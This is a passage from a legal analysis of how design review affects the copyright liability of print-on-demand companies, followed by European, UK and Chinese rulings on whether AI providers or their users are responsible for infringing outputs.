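The print company in the shirt example prints and posts the shirt, so it is probably liable for the Minion whether or not anyone there looked at the design. But an employee opened the file, checked it for blur and approved it, which could affect Universal's case in four ways. A judge might decide that she selected the picture by approving it, which would make the company the one that copies it. She might have recognised that the picture infringed. The company's habit of checking designs might show that it controls what its customers sell, which can disqualify it from the safe harbour. Or the check might help the company, as evidence that it took care and did not infringe wilfully.

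### When approving a picture counts as choosing it

CoStar, which sells information about commercial property, owned the copyright in most of the photographs in its database. LoopNet ran a website where estate agents posted listings, and some of them uploaded CoStar's photographs. The text of a listing went online automatically, but a LoopNet employee looked at each photograph first. If it showed commercial property and carried no copyright notice or other obvious sign of someone else's rights, the employee clicked "accept". By September 2001 CoStar had found more than 300 of its photographs among the site's 33,000 or so subscriber photographs.

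The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia, Maryland and three other states, held 2–1 in *CoStar v. LoopNet* (2004) that LoopNet had not infringed directly. Judge Niemeyer accepted that LoopNet acted with volition when it blocked a photograph. But he reasoned that its employees did not seek out photographs to copy, and that a few seconds' look did not make LoopNet the copier of the ones they let through. He compared the company to a copy shop that posts a guard at the door to turn away customers carrying obviously copyrighted works.

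LoopNet's staff checked some photographs much more closely. After CoStar complained about a photograph, they removed it, marked the listing, and compared any later photograph of that property side by side with the old one. The majority did not count this against LoopNet, reasoning that CoStar could not fairly ask for help in stopping infringement and then sue LoopNet for giving it.

Judge Gregory dissented. An employee had to accept each photograph before it appeared on the site, and Gregory thought this decision was volition in the ordinary dictionary sense, however quickly the employee made it. He imagined a reader sending Edward Steichen's 1905 photograph of the Flatiron Building to a free property magazine, where an intern who doesn't recognise it approves it within seconds. Steichen's estate could sue the magazine, and Gregory saw no reason to give a website more protection.

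The magazine resembles the print company in the shirt example. It would be liable even if software had put the photograph on the page with nobody looking, because it would still have printed copies and given them away. Gregory's example therefore supports holding printers liable, but it is a poor reason to think that a quick look turns a website into a copier. Niemeyer's guard doesn't fit the print company, because the guard watches a machine that customers operate themselves, while the print company's own staff check the file and run the press.

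The majority's distinction between keeping pictures out and picking them makes sense in clear cases. LoopNet's employees kept out photographs that broke two simple rules, while Zillow's moderators picked the photographs for which Zillow was directly liable. The distinction is harder to apply when a company rejects most of what it receives, because turning down 99 designs out of 100 is much the same as choosing one. The reviewer's reasons are probably better evidence of selection than the number of rejections. If the print company's staff put the yellow creature on a page of featured designs because they like it, they have selected it even if they rejected nothing else that day.

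### The blur check at Pixels

A dispute over photographs of Frank Sinatra, James Dean and other stars comes closest to the check in the shirt example. Pixels users had uploaded six pictures by Sid Avery, and the company that owns his copyrights sued Pixels. Pixels sends its orders to outside manufacturers. It admitted to only $114.05 in sales, on which it made $42.93.

In August 2020 a federal court in Los Angeles denied Pixels summary judgment. Goldman's *Another Tough Ruling for Print-on-Demand Vendors* explains that the court did not count a light check for pornography as volition, but had two other concerns. Pixels had called its system fully automated, yet people checked every photograph for blur before an order went to the manufacturer, and the court thought this "human touch" might mean the process was not truly automatic. The court also thought the manufacturers might have been Pixels'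 agents, acting on its behalf and under its control, because one had a name linked to Pixels and one of the products carried a Pixels label.

Pixels won six months later, after a three-day trial without a jury. In *Sid Avery and Associates, Inc. v. Pixels.com, LLC* (2021), Judge Cormac Carney held that Pixels had not infringed directly and that the safe harbour protected it in any case. Pixels doesn't seem to have changed its business between the two rulings, but the judge had a different task at trial and better evidence.

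At summary judgment, a court has to draw reasonable inferences against the party that asked for it. It was reasonable to infer from the blur check that Pixels took some part in choosing or sending the pictures, so the claim survived. At trial, the owner of the photographs had to prove that Pixels caused the copying, and Carney could weigh the testimony himself. The testimony showed that an employee spent only a few seconds looking at enlarged views of the image's four corners for cropping mistakes and visible pixels. Users chose and described the images, which appeared on the site as soon as the users confirmed that they owned the rights.

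Evidence about the manufacturers also helped Pixels. In 2020 the record suggested that they made goods at Pixels' direction and to its specifications. But after the trial, Carney found that Pixels had no control over their employees, materials or prices, or over how they labelled and shipped the goods. Goldman thinks the result depended on this separation between Pixels and the manufacturers. If he is right, the case is much less useful to a company that does its own printing.

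The decision doesn't fully answer the worry about the "human touch". Carney discussed the blur check only when considering whether Pixels controlled the infringement for the purposes of the safe harbour, not in his reasons on volition. The parties had also agreed before trial that Pixels stored the images at users' direction and didn't know that they infringed. A print company can therefore cite the outcome, but it will have to explain for itself why copying is still automatic when a person approves the design. LoopNet's comparison to a guard is probably the best explanation available.

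According to a footnote in the decision, Pixels checked only the images it sold as prints, not those that went on other goods. If the seller had uploaded her creature to Pixels and a buyer had ordered it on a shirt, nobody would have checked the image.

### Reviewers and the safe harbour

The section 512(c) safe harbour seldom protects print companies for the goods they make, but it may still protect them for the shop pages that show the designs. If a company decides what appears on its site, though, a court may conclude that it no longer stores the material at the user's direction, as the safe harbour requires.

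That was the main dispute in the Ninth Circuit's *Mavrix Photographs v. LiveJournal* (2017). LiveJournal hosted a celebrity gossip forum called Oh No They Didn't. Users submitted posts, and volunteer moderators published about a third of them, choosing new and exciting gossip and screening for pornography, harassment and infringement. LiveJournal wanted to sell advertising on the forum, so it hired one of the moderators to lead it full time. Seven posts contained twenty photographs from Mavrix, a celebrity photo agency.

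Judge Carney, who later decided the Pixels case, gave LiveJournal the safe harbour because users had submitted the photographs. The Ninth Circuit reversed him, reasoning that the important step was making the photographs public, which the moderators had done. A jury therefore had to decide whether the moderators were LiveJournal's agents. Unpaid volunteers can be agents, and there was evidence that LiveJournal had given its moderators rules, ranks and a supervisor. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2017) suggested that LiveJournal might have done better if it had not overseen its volunteers. A print company can't really use that approach, because an employee normally checks the files.

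If the moderators were agents, the jury would also have to decide whether they had done more than make users' posts easier to reach. Using software to reformat a file doesn't go beyond that, and neither does some manual checking for infringement or pornography. The judges thought that "extensive, manual, and substantive" review might go beyond it, and left the jury to decide whether LiveJournal's did.

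Under section 512(m) of the Copyright Act, a service need not look for infringements. Read strictly, this protects only a company that doesn't look, and leaves open what happens to one that does. The Ninth Circuit read it more broadly, as a reason not to penalise a company for screening out infringement. That reading fits the provision's purpose better, since Congress is very unlikely to have wanted to protect only services that ignored the problem.

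The newest appellate ruling on the subject is the Second Circuit's *McGucken v. Shutterstock, Inc.* (2026). Shutterstock sells licences for photographs that its contributors upload. Three contributors uploaded 337 photographs by Elliot McGucken, and Shutterstock licensed 165 of these for a total of $2,131.60. Its reviewers spent about 10 to 20 seconds on each image before it went online and accepted around 93%.

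Under the court's ruling, a service can exclude unlawful material, enforce its terms or limit the site to certain subjects without losing the safe harbour, but it loses that protection if its reviewers apply their own aesthetic, editorial or marketing judgement to each image. There was evidence of both kinds of review at Shutterstock. The short reviews and high acceptance rate suggested a routine check, although contributors might also have learned to submit only what Shutterstock liked. But the reviewers had about thirty possible reasons to reject an image, including poor focus, and could forgive poor focus in "a really unique shot". The judges sent the case back for the trial court to decide which kind of review Shutterstock carried out. In April 2026, both sides asked the trial court for a ruling without a trial (Moreno 2026, *Shutterstock, Photographer Clash Over DMCA Safe Harbor*).

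A blur check can be mechanical or involve judgement. If the print company rejects every file below a fixed resolution, the check is almost entirely mechanical. If an employee lets a blurred design through because she thinks it will sell, or turns down a sharp one because it is ugly, she has applied marketing or aesthetic judgement. Goldman (2026), in *Pre-Publication Content Moderation Can Disqualify Services from the DMCA 512(c) Safe Harbor*, complains that the ruling makes results harder to predict and raises the cost of defending a case. He is probably right, because the result may depend on how thousands of employees' decisions looked on average, which only internal documents and testimony can show.

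The same evidence affects the safe harbour's separate condition about control and profit. The Second Circuit asks whether the company has a substantial influence on what its users post, and considers both its review of posts and any detailed advice it gives contributors. A print company that tells sellers which styles to upload and then approves each file has a weaker claim to the safe harbour than one that only approves files.

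The timing of the check may also matter. LoopNet, LiveJournal and Shutterstock all reviewed material before the public could see it. At Pixels the picture went online at once, and an employee looked at it only after someone had ordered a print. That check can't have decided what appeared on the site, so it should threaten the safe harbour for shop pages less. No court seems to have relied on this difference. The drawback of checking so late is that an infringing picture of a Minion could stay on the site for months before anyone ordered a print.

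### What the reviewer learns

A service can also lose the safe harbour if it doesn't quickly remove material once it knows of a specific infringement, or of facts that would make the infringement obvious to a reasonable person. Lawyers call the second kind red-flag knowledge. In *Mavrix* the Ninth Circuit said a jury should consider what the moderators knew, and whether a watermark with the agency's web address made the infringement obvious. Shutterstock did better on this point because its system had removed the data attached to McGucken's photographs, including any that named him, before a reviewer could see it.

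An employee will probably recognize a Minion even without a watermark, but she may not know whether the design infringes, because some print companies sell licensed goods. Zazzle, for example, sold products with images from Disney, Warner Bros. and Marvel, according to *Greg Young Publishing v. Zazzle*. At a company like that, she needs to check who uploaded the design. A Minion from a studio's official account is probably fine, but one from a small shop whose other designs are all cats probably infringes.

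At Pixels, the employee who looked only at the corners might not have seen the creature. Not knowing about it protects the company, but a studio could argue that the check was designed to keep the company from knowing.

The reviewer's knowledge matters less to other parts of the case. Since *Cox*, knowledge alone doesn't make a company a contributory infringer, and it doesn't usually decide who made a copy. Judge Frimpong's ruling on Twitter is an exception, and Goldman points out that Frimpong distinguished *Zillow* because Zillow had honoured the notices it received.

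Whether an employee recognizes the design matters more when it is a logo, because the company could lose its protection as an innocent printer if they knowingly approved a sportswear brand's mark.

### Care that the company knew wasn't working

Checks are often the main evidence of whether infringement was wilful, meaning that the infringer knew about it or was reckless. The best example is the later part of the Zazzle case. After the court ruled that Zazzle had no safe harbour for the goods it made, Zazzle conceded that it had infringed 35 paintings, and the 2017 trial was about money and wilfulness. The jury awarded $460,800.

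Goldman reports that the awards ranged from $200 to $66,800 per painting. Five were above $30,000, the most a jury can award for a work without finding wilful infringement. The trial judge cut those five to $30,000 each, which reduced the total by $109,700. The five must therefore have originally come to $259,700, or about $52,000 each, which was more than half of all the money awarded. The other thirty averaged about $6,700.

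The judge saw no recklessness because Zazzle had taken many steps against infringement. It had a policy against it, made users promise they had the rights, and employed between 30 and 50 people to enforce the policy. It had removed every listing the publisher complained about and used keyword searches to look for more. He thought Zazzle didn't know from a complaint about one copy of a painting that other copies on the site were unauthorised.

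On appeal, the Ninth Circuit took a harsher view in *Greg Young Publishing, Inc. v. Zazzle, Inc* (2019), holding that a company can be reckless if it knowingly relies on "obviously insufficient oversight mechanisms". Zazzle had left its system unchanged for two years despite repeated notice that it wasn't working. The publisher had supplied a catalogue of its paintings, but Zazzle never gave it to the people who reviewed designs. Zazzle also relied on users' promises, some of which it knew were false, and let a user who had marketed more than 2,000 infringing products stay on its site. The court restored the jury's full award.

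Goldman objects in *More Evidence That Print-on-Demand Vendors May Be Doomed* that reviewers can't memorise the catalogues of millions of copyright owners, and he asks what Zazzle could realistically have done. This is a fair objection to any general duty to recognise infringement, but it is weaker here because the publisher had complained repeatedly and supplied pictures of the works. Zazzle could have given its reviewers the catalogue and closed one account. The decision is unpublished, so it doesn't bind later courts, and the judges decided only that a reasonable jury could find recklessness.

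The law firm Proskauer advises print-on-demand sites to keep a well-managed team that can stop infringing images from reappearing after removal. That is probably the right priority, because once Universal has complained about an image of a Minion, letting another through looks much worse than missing the first.

Another part of the wilfulness standard is a problem for print companies that check only for quality. As the trial judge summarised the Ninth Circuit's cases, a company can infringe wilfully if its approval process "never explicitly asks about copyrights at all", or if it is generally aware that a design might be unauthorised and makes no attempt to find out. The print company in the example pays someone to look at every design and has told her to look for blur. A studio could argue that adding a question about copyright would have cost almost nothing.

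### Does liability for checking discourage checking?

Technology companies have long complained that courts punish them for checking. Project DISCO's *The Ninth Circuit's Erroneous Discouragement of Moderators in Mavrix v. LiveJournal* is an example. It comes from an industry association that had filed a brief supporting LiveJournal. The general argument has four steps:

1. A company that checks designs can lose protection, or gain knowledge, in ways that a company which never looks does not.
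2. Companies will respond by checking less.
3. With less checking, more infringing designs will reach the public.
4. So courts should not count checking against the company that does it.

Checking designs can increase the legal risk for some hosting services. If Shutterstock had published every upload unseen, McGucken would have had a much weaker argument that its staff chose his photographs. Checking mostly doesn't increase the risk for a company that prints, because the company is strictly liable for infringing goods however careful it was, and it generally has no safe harbour for them to lose by checking. If an employee stops a Minion design before it is printed, there is no infringing shirt to sue over. If she misses it, the company is usually no worse off than if nobody had looked.

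The main exception is wilfulness, because a check can leave a record showing that the company knew. The Zazzle awards allow a rough illustration. Suppose a company would print 100 infringing designs without a check, and a check would stop 70 of them. At $6,700 each, the average for works that Zazzle did not infringe wilfully, the company would owe about $670,000 without the check and $201,000 with it. If a jury found ten of the 30 missed designs wilful, at $52,000 each, the total with the check would rise to about $654,000. The check would therefore reduce damages unless juries treated more than about a third of the misses as wilful. These totals are only illustrative, since few infringing designs ever lead to an award. The example also assumes that a jury would never find a company reckless for not checking, so it understates the benefit of checking.

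Step 2 is also doubtful. Companies check designs because customers return blurred prints and complain about obscene ones, and LoopNet checked photographs because it wanted only pictures of property on its property website. They would keep checking whatever copyright law required. The law is more likely to affect what they tell their staff to look for. A company that fears learning of infringement could tell reviewers to check only sharpness and ignore what the picture shows. That would be a bad result, so judges have good reason to count it against a company if its approval process includes no copyright check.

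Even if the first three steps were right, courts could protect checks for infringement without protecting every decision a reviewer makes. LiveJournal's moderators chose gossip that would attract readers, which helped its business but did little for copyright owners. The appeals courts are trying to separate checking for infringement from choosing content, but one employee may do both at the same time.

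Congress accepted a similar argument for defamation when it passed section 230 after the Prodigy decision. Copyright law's only counterpart is section 512(m), whereas EU law has an express rule on voluntary checks by hosting services. Goldman's complaint about printers is almost the opposite of the industry's. He thinks checking protects them too little, because they remain liable for every infringing design, and every close variation of one, that their reviewers and filters miss, and he wants Congress to intervene. His account of the law is accurate, but strict liability also gives printers a strong reason to improve their checks, and a shop that sells pirated posters is likewise liable for them however many others it declined to stock.

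### Five versions of the yellow-creature shirt

Suppose that the print company displays the seller's design on its own shop page, prints the shirt when a buyer orders it, and has never had a complaint from Universal. The table covers five versions of this case, in which the check differs but the design always gets through. On the reasoning in *CafePress* and *Zazzle*, the company is probably directly liable for the shirt in all five and has no safe harbour for it. The entries are predictions of the effect of the check alone, so the column on direct liability matters most to a company like Pixels, which sends its printing out.

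| Check before printing | Does the check add to direct liability? | Safe harbour for the shop page | Wilfulness | What no court has decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | Available | Unlikely without earlier warnings | Whether knowing that users often upload famous characters makes it reckless not to look |
| Automatic filter | No | Available | Unlikely, unless the company knew that the filter was failing | Whether the company knows what its filter detected |
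| Employee checks for blur | Probably not | Probably available if the standard is fixed | Possible, because nobody asked about copyright | Whether approving each file for quality is volition when the company owns the press |
| Employee checks for infringement and misses it | No | Probably available | Least likely, unless the company knew that the check was failing | How thorough a check of AI-generated designs must be |
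| Employee recognises the Minion and approves it | Possibly | Lost if she knew it was unlicensed | Very likely if she knew it was unlicensed | Whether knowing approval makes a company the copier when a contractor prints |

With no check, the company can truthfully say it never saw the creature. This doesn't help with direct liability, but it does help with the safe harbour for the shop page, since section 512(m) doesn't require a service to examine its users' files. Wilfulness depends largely on how specific the "general awareness" has to be. Anyone who runs a print site knows that people upload film characters. If that were enough, nearly every print company without a check would be reckless, and the Zazzle trial judge's view that the company must suspect a particular copy would be a sensible limit. The appeals court reversed his finding on wilfulness but did not discuss that point.

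An automatic filter leaves a record of how it scored each design. Suppose it rates the creature as 60% likely to be a Minion, but the company blocks only designs that score above 80%. The company can argue that it knew nothing, because nobody read the score and the Second Circuit asks what a service was subjectively aware of. A studio would answer that the company chose the 80% threshold. The company could have an honest reason to set it high, since these tools flag many harmless pictures, but that reason would be less convincing if complaints showed that Minions regularly scored between 60% and 80%. A program that also ranks designs by likely sales raises a different question, because it applies the marketing judgement that the Second Circuit held against human reviewers, but without a person making that judgement.

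A person who checks a design for blur sees the picture but isn't asked whether it might infringe copyright. If she later says she never noticed a Minion's goggles, a jury may not believe her, because the Minions are so famous. It would be more likely to believe her about the mascot of an obscure game. Frankfurt Kurnit describes the check at Pixels as cursory, and courts have generally not held cursory checks against companies. A print company can keep its check cursory by using a fixed resolution rule, but it could still be accused of never asking about copyright.

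A check for infringement is the best of the five for the company, even when it fails. Niemeyer praised LoopNet's check for furthering the aims of copyright law, and the Ninth Circuit has suggested that screening for infringement can be consistent with the safe harbour. But LoopNet's employees looked for copyright notices, which would rarely work on generated pictures. The yellow creature, for example, came out of the model without one. A company that receives many AI-generated designs and keeps looking only for notices may eventually know that its check is useless, which is close to Zazzle's position. A better check would have employees consider whether they recognise the character and run an image search if they are unsure. The company might also require sellers to disclose which designs they generated, so that staff could spend longer on those.

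A reviewer who recognises the Minion and approves the design anyway gives Universal its best evidence. If she knew the seller had no licence, the company would have actual knowledge through her and would lose the safe harbour for the page unless it quickly took the design down. Universal would also have a strong case that the infringement was wilful. If she assumed the seller had a licence, the company would be in a better position, but a jury would probably ask why she didn't check the seller's account.

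Her approval might even affect direct liability where a contractor runs the press. The majority excused LoopNet because its employees looked too briefly to be choosing, and because their checks could only reduce copying. Neither reason applies to someone who knows what the picture is and sends it to be printed. A studio could argue that the company instigated the copying under the *Zillow* test. It could also argue inducement, even after *Cox*, because sending a contractor a file known to infringe with an order to print it is an active step that encourages infringement. However, the court in *Netcom* treated knowledge as irrelevant to who makes a copy, and Pixels' orders went to its manufacturers automatically in the ordinary course of business.

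## Europe, the United Kingdom and China

Courts in Europe and China don't use the American volition test, but they still have to decide whether the provider or the user is responsible for an output, and some have already done so after hearing evidence. The EU also has a written rule on whether a company that checks its users' uploads should lose its protection as a host, a question US judges are still working out in the Shutterstock case.

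### Neutral hosts and active ones

EU law protects services that store material for users, much as section 512(c) does in the US. The rule is now in Article 6 of the Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024. A host isn't liable for what a user stores unless it knows the material is illegal and doesn't remove it quickly. Unlike the US safe harbour, which covers only copyright, the EU exemption also covers trademark infringement and other illegal content.

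The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, requires the host to be neutral. A company can't use the exemption if it plays an "active role" that gives it knowledge of the material or control over it. In a 2011 case brought by L'Oréal, the Court said eBay would play such a role if it helped sellers improve the presentation of their offers or promoted those offers.

The leading copyright decision is *YouTube and Cyando* (2021), which joined two German disputes. A music producer had sued YouTube over recordings of the singer Sarah Brightman that users had uploaded, and the publisher Elsevier had sued Cyando, whose file-hosting service held copies of its textbooks. The court held that a platform does not communicate its users' uploads to the public, which only the copyright owner may do, merely by operating. It does so if it leaves up a file that it knows to be unlawful, helps to select unlawful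 material, offers tools meant for illegal sharing, or otherwise contributes to the infringement beyond running the platform. A platform can also be liable if it knows, or ought to know, that its users generally share protected works illegally, and it doesn't take the technical measures that a reasonably careful operator would take.

That last rule is close to the theory that the US Supreme Court rejected in *Cox*. If a European court saw an image service as a platform for its users' pictures, the service would have trouble defending a choice to leave every character's name unblocked after receiving a letter like the one Disney sent Midjourney.

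The judges were more lenient about the hosting exemption. They held that automatically indexing videos, letting people search them, recommending some of them and using software to detect infringing ones did not amount to an active role for YouTube. Knowing in general that some users infringe does not end the exemption, because the host must know about specific illegal material. But a platform that has itself communicated works to the public cannot rely on the exemption.

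In *Louboutin v. Amazon* (2022), other sellers had used Amazon's site to offer shoes with red soles, which Christian Louboutin had registered as a trademark. Amazon could infringe only by using the mark itself. The Court of Justice told national judges to ask whether a reasonably observant shopper would connect the mark with Amazon's own services, especially by thinking that Amazon was selling the shoes in its own name. The Court considered it relevant that Amazon presented its own and other sellers' offers in the same way, under its logo, and that it stored and shipped other sellers' goods. US judges considered similar facts in the cases about Redbubble's packaging and Walmart's listings. A marketplace that sent out a seller's shirt in its own branded parcel would therefore face a similar risk in Europe, whoever printed the shirt.

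Under Article 7 of the Digital Services Act, a host does not lose its exemption from liability "solely because" it looks for illegal content on its own initiative, in good faith and diligently. The rule applies to checks by people as well as software. The regulation's preamble adds that companies using automated tools should take reasonable steps to limit errors, which could matter to a print site that relies on a model to recognise characters.

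Article 7 protects only efforts to find and deal with illegal content or to comply with the law. If an employee opens the seller's file only to see whether it is blurred, the company would have to argue that this is not an active role. It probably isn't, since the check is technical and doesn't assess what the picture shows. Putting the design on a page of recommended shirts looks more like the active role the Court described in the eBay case. If the employee recognises the Minion during a check and knows that nobody licensed it, the company also has knowledge of the infringement and must take the page down quickly or lose the exemption for it.

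For copyright, this may differ little from the Second Circuit's approach, which also allows screening for infringement. The difference is larger for logos because US trademark law has no equivalent safe harbour.

### Content the service generates

The exemption in Article 6 covers information "provided by a recipient of the service", meaning the user. The preamble says it does not apply to information that comes from the provider itself. On that wording, it should not protect an image service for a Minion that its model drew from a seller's seven-word prompt. The service could correctly reply that it keeps the picture in her account at her request, but it would still be storing something it had made.

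A Munich court applied this reasoning to AI-written text in May 2026. Two related publishing companies had objected to the "AI overview" that Google displayed when someone searched for one of their names with the German word for "scam", which Google's search box suggested. The overview began with "yes", described the supposed scam and advised readers what to do. It had confused the publishers with other businesses, and none of the pages it linked to made that connection.

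LG München I (2026) held Google directly responsible for a false statement in its AI overview. The court treated the overview as Google's own content, because Google had introduced the AI and only Google could influence the algorithms behind it. Article 6 therefore did not apply, and the court rejected Google's argument that, as a search engine operator, it was liable only after someone pointed out an obvious violation. The court also held that readers' ability to check the links did not excuse the false statement. It worried that the publishers would otherwise have nobody to sue, because no website had made the statement.

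This ruling is an interim injunction from a court of first instance and concerns companies' reputations, so it is only indirect authority on copyright. The worry about a gap in liability is also weaker for the shirt, because Universal can sue the seller. The court's reasoning about whose content it is should carry over well. Of these rulings, this one also comes closest to calling an AI provider a publisher, although the judges described the statement as Google's own.

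The case is harder when a user uploads a still from *Despicable Me* and asks for a Santa hat on the Minion, because the result combines information from the user and the model. The exemption might protect the service for storing the still, but the new picture is probably the service's own information.

### The lyrics case in Munich

In November 2025, another chamber of the same court gave the most detailed European ruling on who makes an output. GEMA, which collects royalties for composers and lyricists in Germany, had sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer". GEMA's lawyers had asked ChatGPT, with web search switched off, for the lyrics of each song, or for its chorus or a particular verse. The court considered the text ChatGPT returned too close to the originals.

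OpenAI argued that its users were responsible, because lyrics would appear only if a user asked for them. The Munich court, LG München I, disagreed: "The defendants, not the users, are responsible for this" (Euronews, 2025). Its judgment, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), reaches that result separately for public communication and for copying, because German law has different rules on who is responsible for each.

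On public communication, the judges reasoned that OpenAI had given the public access to lyrics that its models had memorised. It had designed the models, prepared the training data, which included the lyrics, and run the training. The prompts were simple and did not dictate the content. OpenAI asked the judges to limit its liability by applying the factors from *YouTube and Cyando*. The judges replied that those factors exist to extend liability to intermediaries, whereas OpenAI had acted directly. They added that OpenAI would lose under the factors anyway, because it played a central role and had known since at least 2021 that its models memorised training material.

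To decide who made a copy, German courts use a test from criminal law and look for the person who had control over the act. In the OpenAI case, the judges cited a 2024 decision of the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, that the maker of a copy is whoever technically produces it. They found that OpenAI had control because it ran the models and was responsible for what they had memorised. A user who provoked the output could take over that control, but asking a simple question is not provocation. The judges also held that a user does not become the copier merely by triggering the copying with a prompt.

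Germany's Federal Court of Justice has treated the user of an online radio recorder as the maker of the recordings, much as the US court did in Cablevision with the user of a video recorder. The Munich court distinguished the radio recorder case because OpenAI's models are not recording devices and OpenAI had largely determined their content.

The ruling differs from much of the US debate on prompts that name a work. Someone who asks for the lyrics of "Männer" has chosen the song, much as Cablevision's customers chose a programme, and Perplexity relies on that kind of choice in its defence. In Munich, naming the song made no difference, because a title contains none of the lyrics. By the same reasoning, "a Minion waving" would be a simple prompt, and the provider would be responsible for the picture even though the user named the character. This seems a little too generous to users who know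 exactly what they want. OpenAI also had a reasonable argument that GEMA's lawyers had provoked some of the outputs. They had run some prompts through customised chatbots instructed to act as experts able to reproduce lyrics completely, but the judges still considered the prompts simple.

Treating the provider as the maker also removes defences that a user might have. German law allows people to make some copies for private use, but the judges held that a company can't rely on this exception. They also rejected the exception for pastiche, a kind of artistic imitation, because a model has no personality to express and the prompts had no artistic content. A fan might therefore be allowed to make a private picture of Darth Vader that an image service could not lawfully make.

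The law firm Clifford Chance complains in *AI and copyright* that the judges did not clearly separate liability for training, for using the model and for generating outputs. That criticism seems fair for the reasoning on memorisation, but less so for the part on outputs, which has its own order and analysis of who is responsible. The court ordered OpenAI to stop, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach, and held it liable for damages. OpenAI appealed. The appeal was still under way in August 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026), and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists it as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

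### Typing in the words and getting the tune

In GEMA's second case, against the American music generator Suno, the users supplied much more of the work. GEMA's staff and lawyers typed in the original lyrics, title and musical style of six songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young", but gave no instructions about melody, harmony or rhythm. According to the facts in LG München I (2026), they entered the same prompt 176 times for one song and 124 times for another. Suno returns two recordings for each prompt, so their 338 prompts gave them roughly 670 to choose from. GEMA said it picked the clearest example for each song.

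GEMA argued that lyrics determine only which syllables are stressed, leaving the model plenty of freedom over the tune. On 31 July 2026 the court ordered Suno to stop copying the adapted songs in its outputs and communicating them to the public. Typing in the lyrics, even 176 times, therefore did not move responsibility for the music from Suno to the user. In a US case on the same facts, Suno would probably argue at length that the prompts had provoked the outputs.

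A studio could cite this result against the argument that a user who describes a Minion's goggles, strap and capsule shape has made the picture herself. The analogy is imperfect because the song's lyrics and melody are separate contributions, while a detailed description covers part of the protected drawing.

Part of the ruling would be of little use to Universal. Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* notes that the court accepted jurisdiction over training in the US under a rule that only collecting societies can use. The finding on outputs doesn't depend on that rule, because users could call up the recordings in Germany. CMS, another law firm, reports that the court found the outputs infringed the right to make the songs available to the public, and that the judgment is not final.

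### The first case before the Court of Justice

The Munich judgments do not bind courts elsewhere in the EU, but a ruling from the Court of Justice on EU law would. Like Company, which runs several Hungarian news sites, sued Google's Irish subsidiary over the chatbot Gemini. A Budapest court referred four questions to the Court of Justice in April 2025, and the Court held a hearing in March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*, which lists the case as still under deliberation. Two of the questions are about training. The other two are about the chatbot's answers, and one is whether the provider has reproduced an article when a user's instruction matches or refers to its text and the answer displays part of it.

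On 3 November 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court of Justice of the European Union, gave his opinion in Like Company's case against Google. According to the Court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he recommended that the judges not answer the questions about training, because nothing suggested that Google had trained Gemini's models on Like Company's articles and the right the company relied on covers only the online use of press publications. He thought the chatbot's retrieval of articles to answer questions was an online use and could infringe.

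Nasz Dziennik's *UE/ Opinia rzecznika TSUE* (2026) reports that, in the Advocate General's view, infringement depends on whether the chatbot had unlawful access to the article, for example by getting round a paywall, and whether its answer reports only facts or copies the protected form in which the publisher expressed them. Rzeczpospolita's *Chatbot streścił artykuł o delfinach. Spór o prawa wydawców przed TSUE* (2026) describes the test more simply, saying that the AI provider is the infringer if the answer replaces reading the article.

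Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) presents the opinion as a loss for Google, though the advice on the training questions favours Google. The Court often follows its advocates general but does not have to, and it had not ruled by early December 2026.

The case may be of limited help to a film studio. The press publishers' right was written to be used against online services, so the provider is already the expected defendant, and Universal doesn't have that right in the Minions. Gemini, like Perplexity, also fetches the article while answering, which an image model usually doesn't do. But if the Court answers the question about users in general terms, it could settle for all 27 member states whether a user whose prompt refers to a work is treated as the one who copied it.

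### Getty's watermarks and the English courts

English copyright law makes a person liable for doing a restricted act, such as copying, and also for authorising someone else to do it. Authorisation is the closest English equivalent of US secondary liability. Clifford Chance reported in a summer 2026 survey that no court had given a substantive judgment on whether an AI provider authorises its users' infringements.

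Older cases could support either side. In 1988 the House of Lords held that Amstrad had not authorised copying by selling a twin-deck cassette recorder, because it gave buyers the power to copy but did not claim to give them the right. Later courts held that file-sharing sites had authorised infringement by indexing pirated material and guiding users to it. Clifford Chance expects the outcome for AI to depend on how much control the provider keeps and whether it uses effective filters. A hosted image service without filters would therefore be in a much worse position than Amstrad. A claimant might also argue that providers often tell users they own the output, which is closer to granting a right than anything Amstrad told its customers.

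Getty could have tested some of this in its case against Stability AI, but it dropped its copyright claims over outputs before the trial ended. It continued to argue that the Stable Diffusion model was an infringing copy brought into the UK. The judge, Joanna Smith, rejected this argument in November 2025 because the model did not store Getty's photographs. In December she allowed Getty to appeal on that point, which concerns the model and not the pictures it generates.

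The judgment's only ruling on responsibility for outputs is therefore about the watermarks, which are trademarks. Stability argued that the user's prompt had produced them, but Smith held the model's provider responsible because it controlled which images the model learned from. She found that Stability had infringed in a few instances, and described her findings as historic and very limited in scope.

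Her reasoning resembles the Munich court's and fits unrequested outputs especially well. Someone who asks for a Japanese temple garden doesn't want another company's watermark on it. A studio could make the same argument about a Minion that appeared when a user asked for a banana-stall mascot. The decision is less helpful when the user types "Minion", because that user chose the infringing character. An English judge deciding who copied a character would also not have to follow it, because it is a trademark decision and the test was whether Stability itself used the signs in the course of trade.

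### Two Ultraman cases

Chinese courts have ruled on two claims over the Japanese television superhero Ultraman, both brought by a Shanghai company that held rights in the character. The courts took different approaches, which Ran, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *China GenAI Litigation Update*, describe as objective, or strict, in one case and based on fault in the other. They point out that previous judgments don't bind Chinese courts.

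In the first case, which the Guangzhou Internet Court decided in February 2024, the defendant ran a website with a chatbot and an image generator. Prompts about Ultraman produced pictures substantially similar to the character. The company had not built the model but passed prompts to one that another firm supplied. The court held that the company had infringed the rights of reproduction and online communication, without considering whether it could have controlled the output or what part the user had played. The US ruling on Quizlet left open whether a business that offers image generation through another company's model is liable. The Munich court's reasons centre on training and would not clearly apply to such a business, but the Guangzhou court held one liable.

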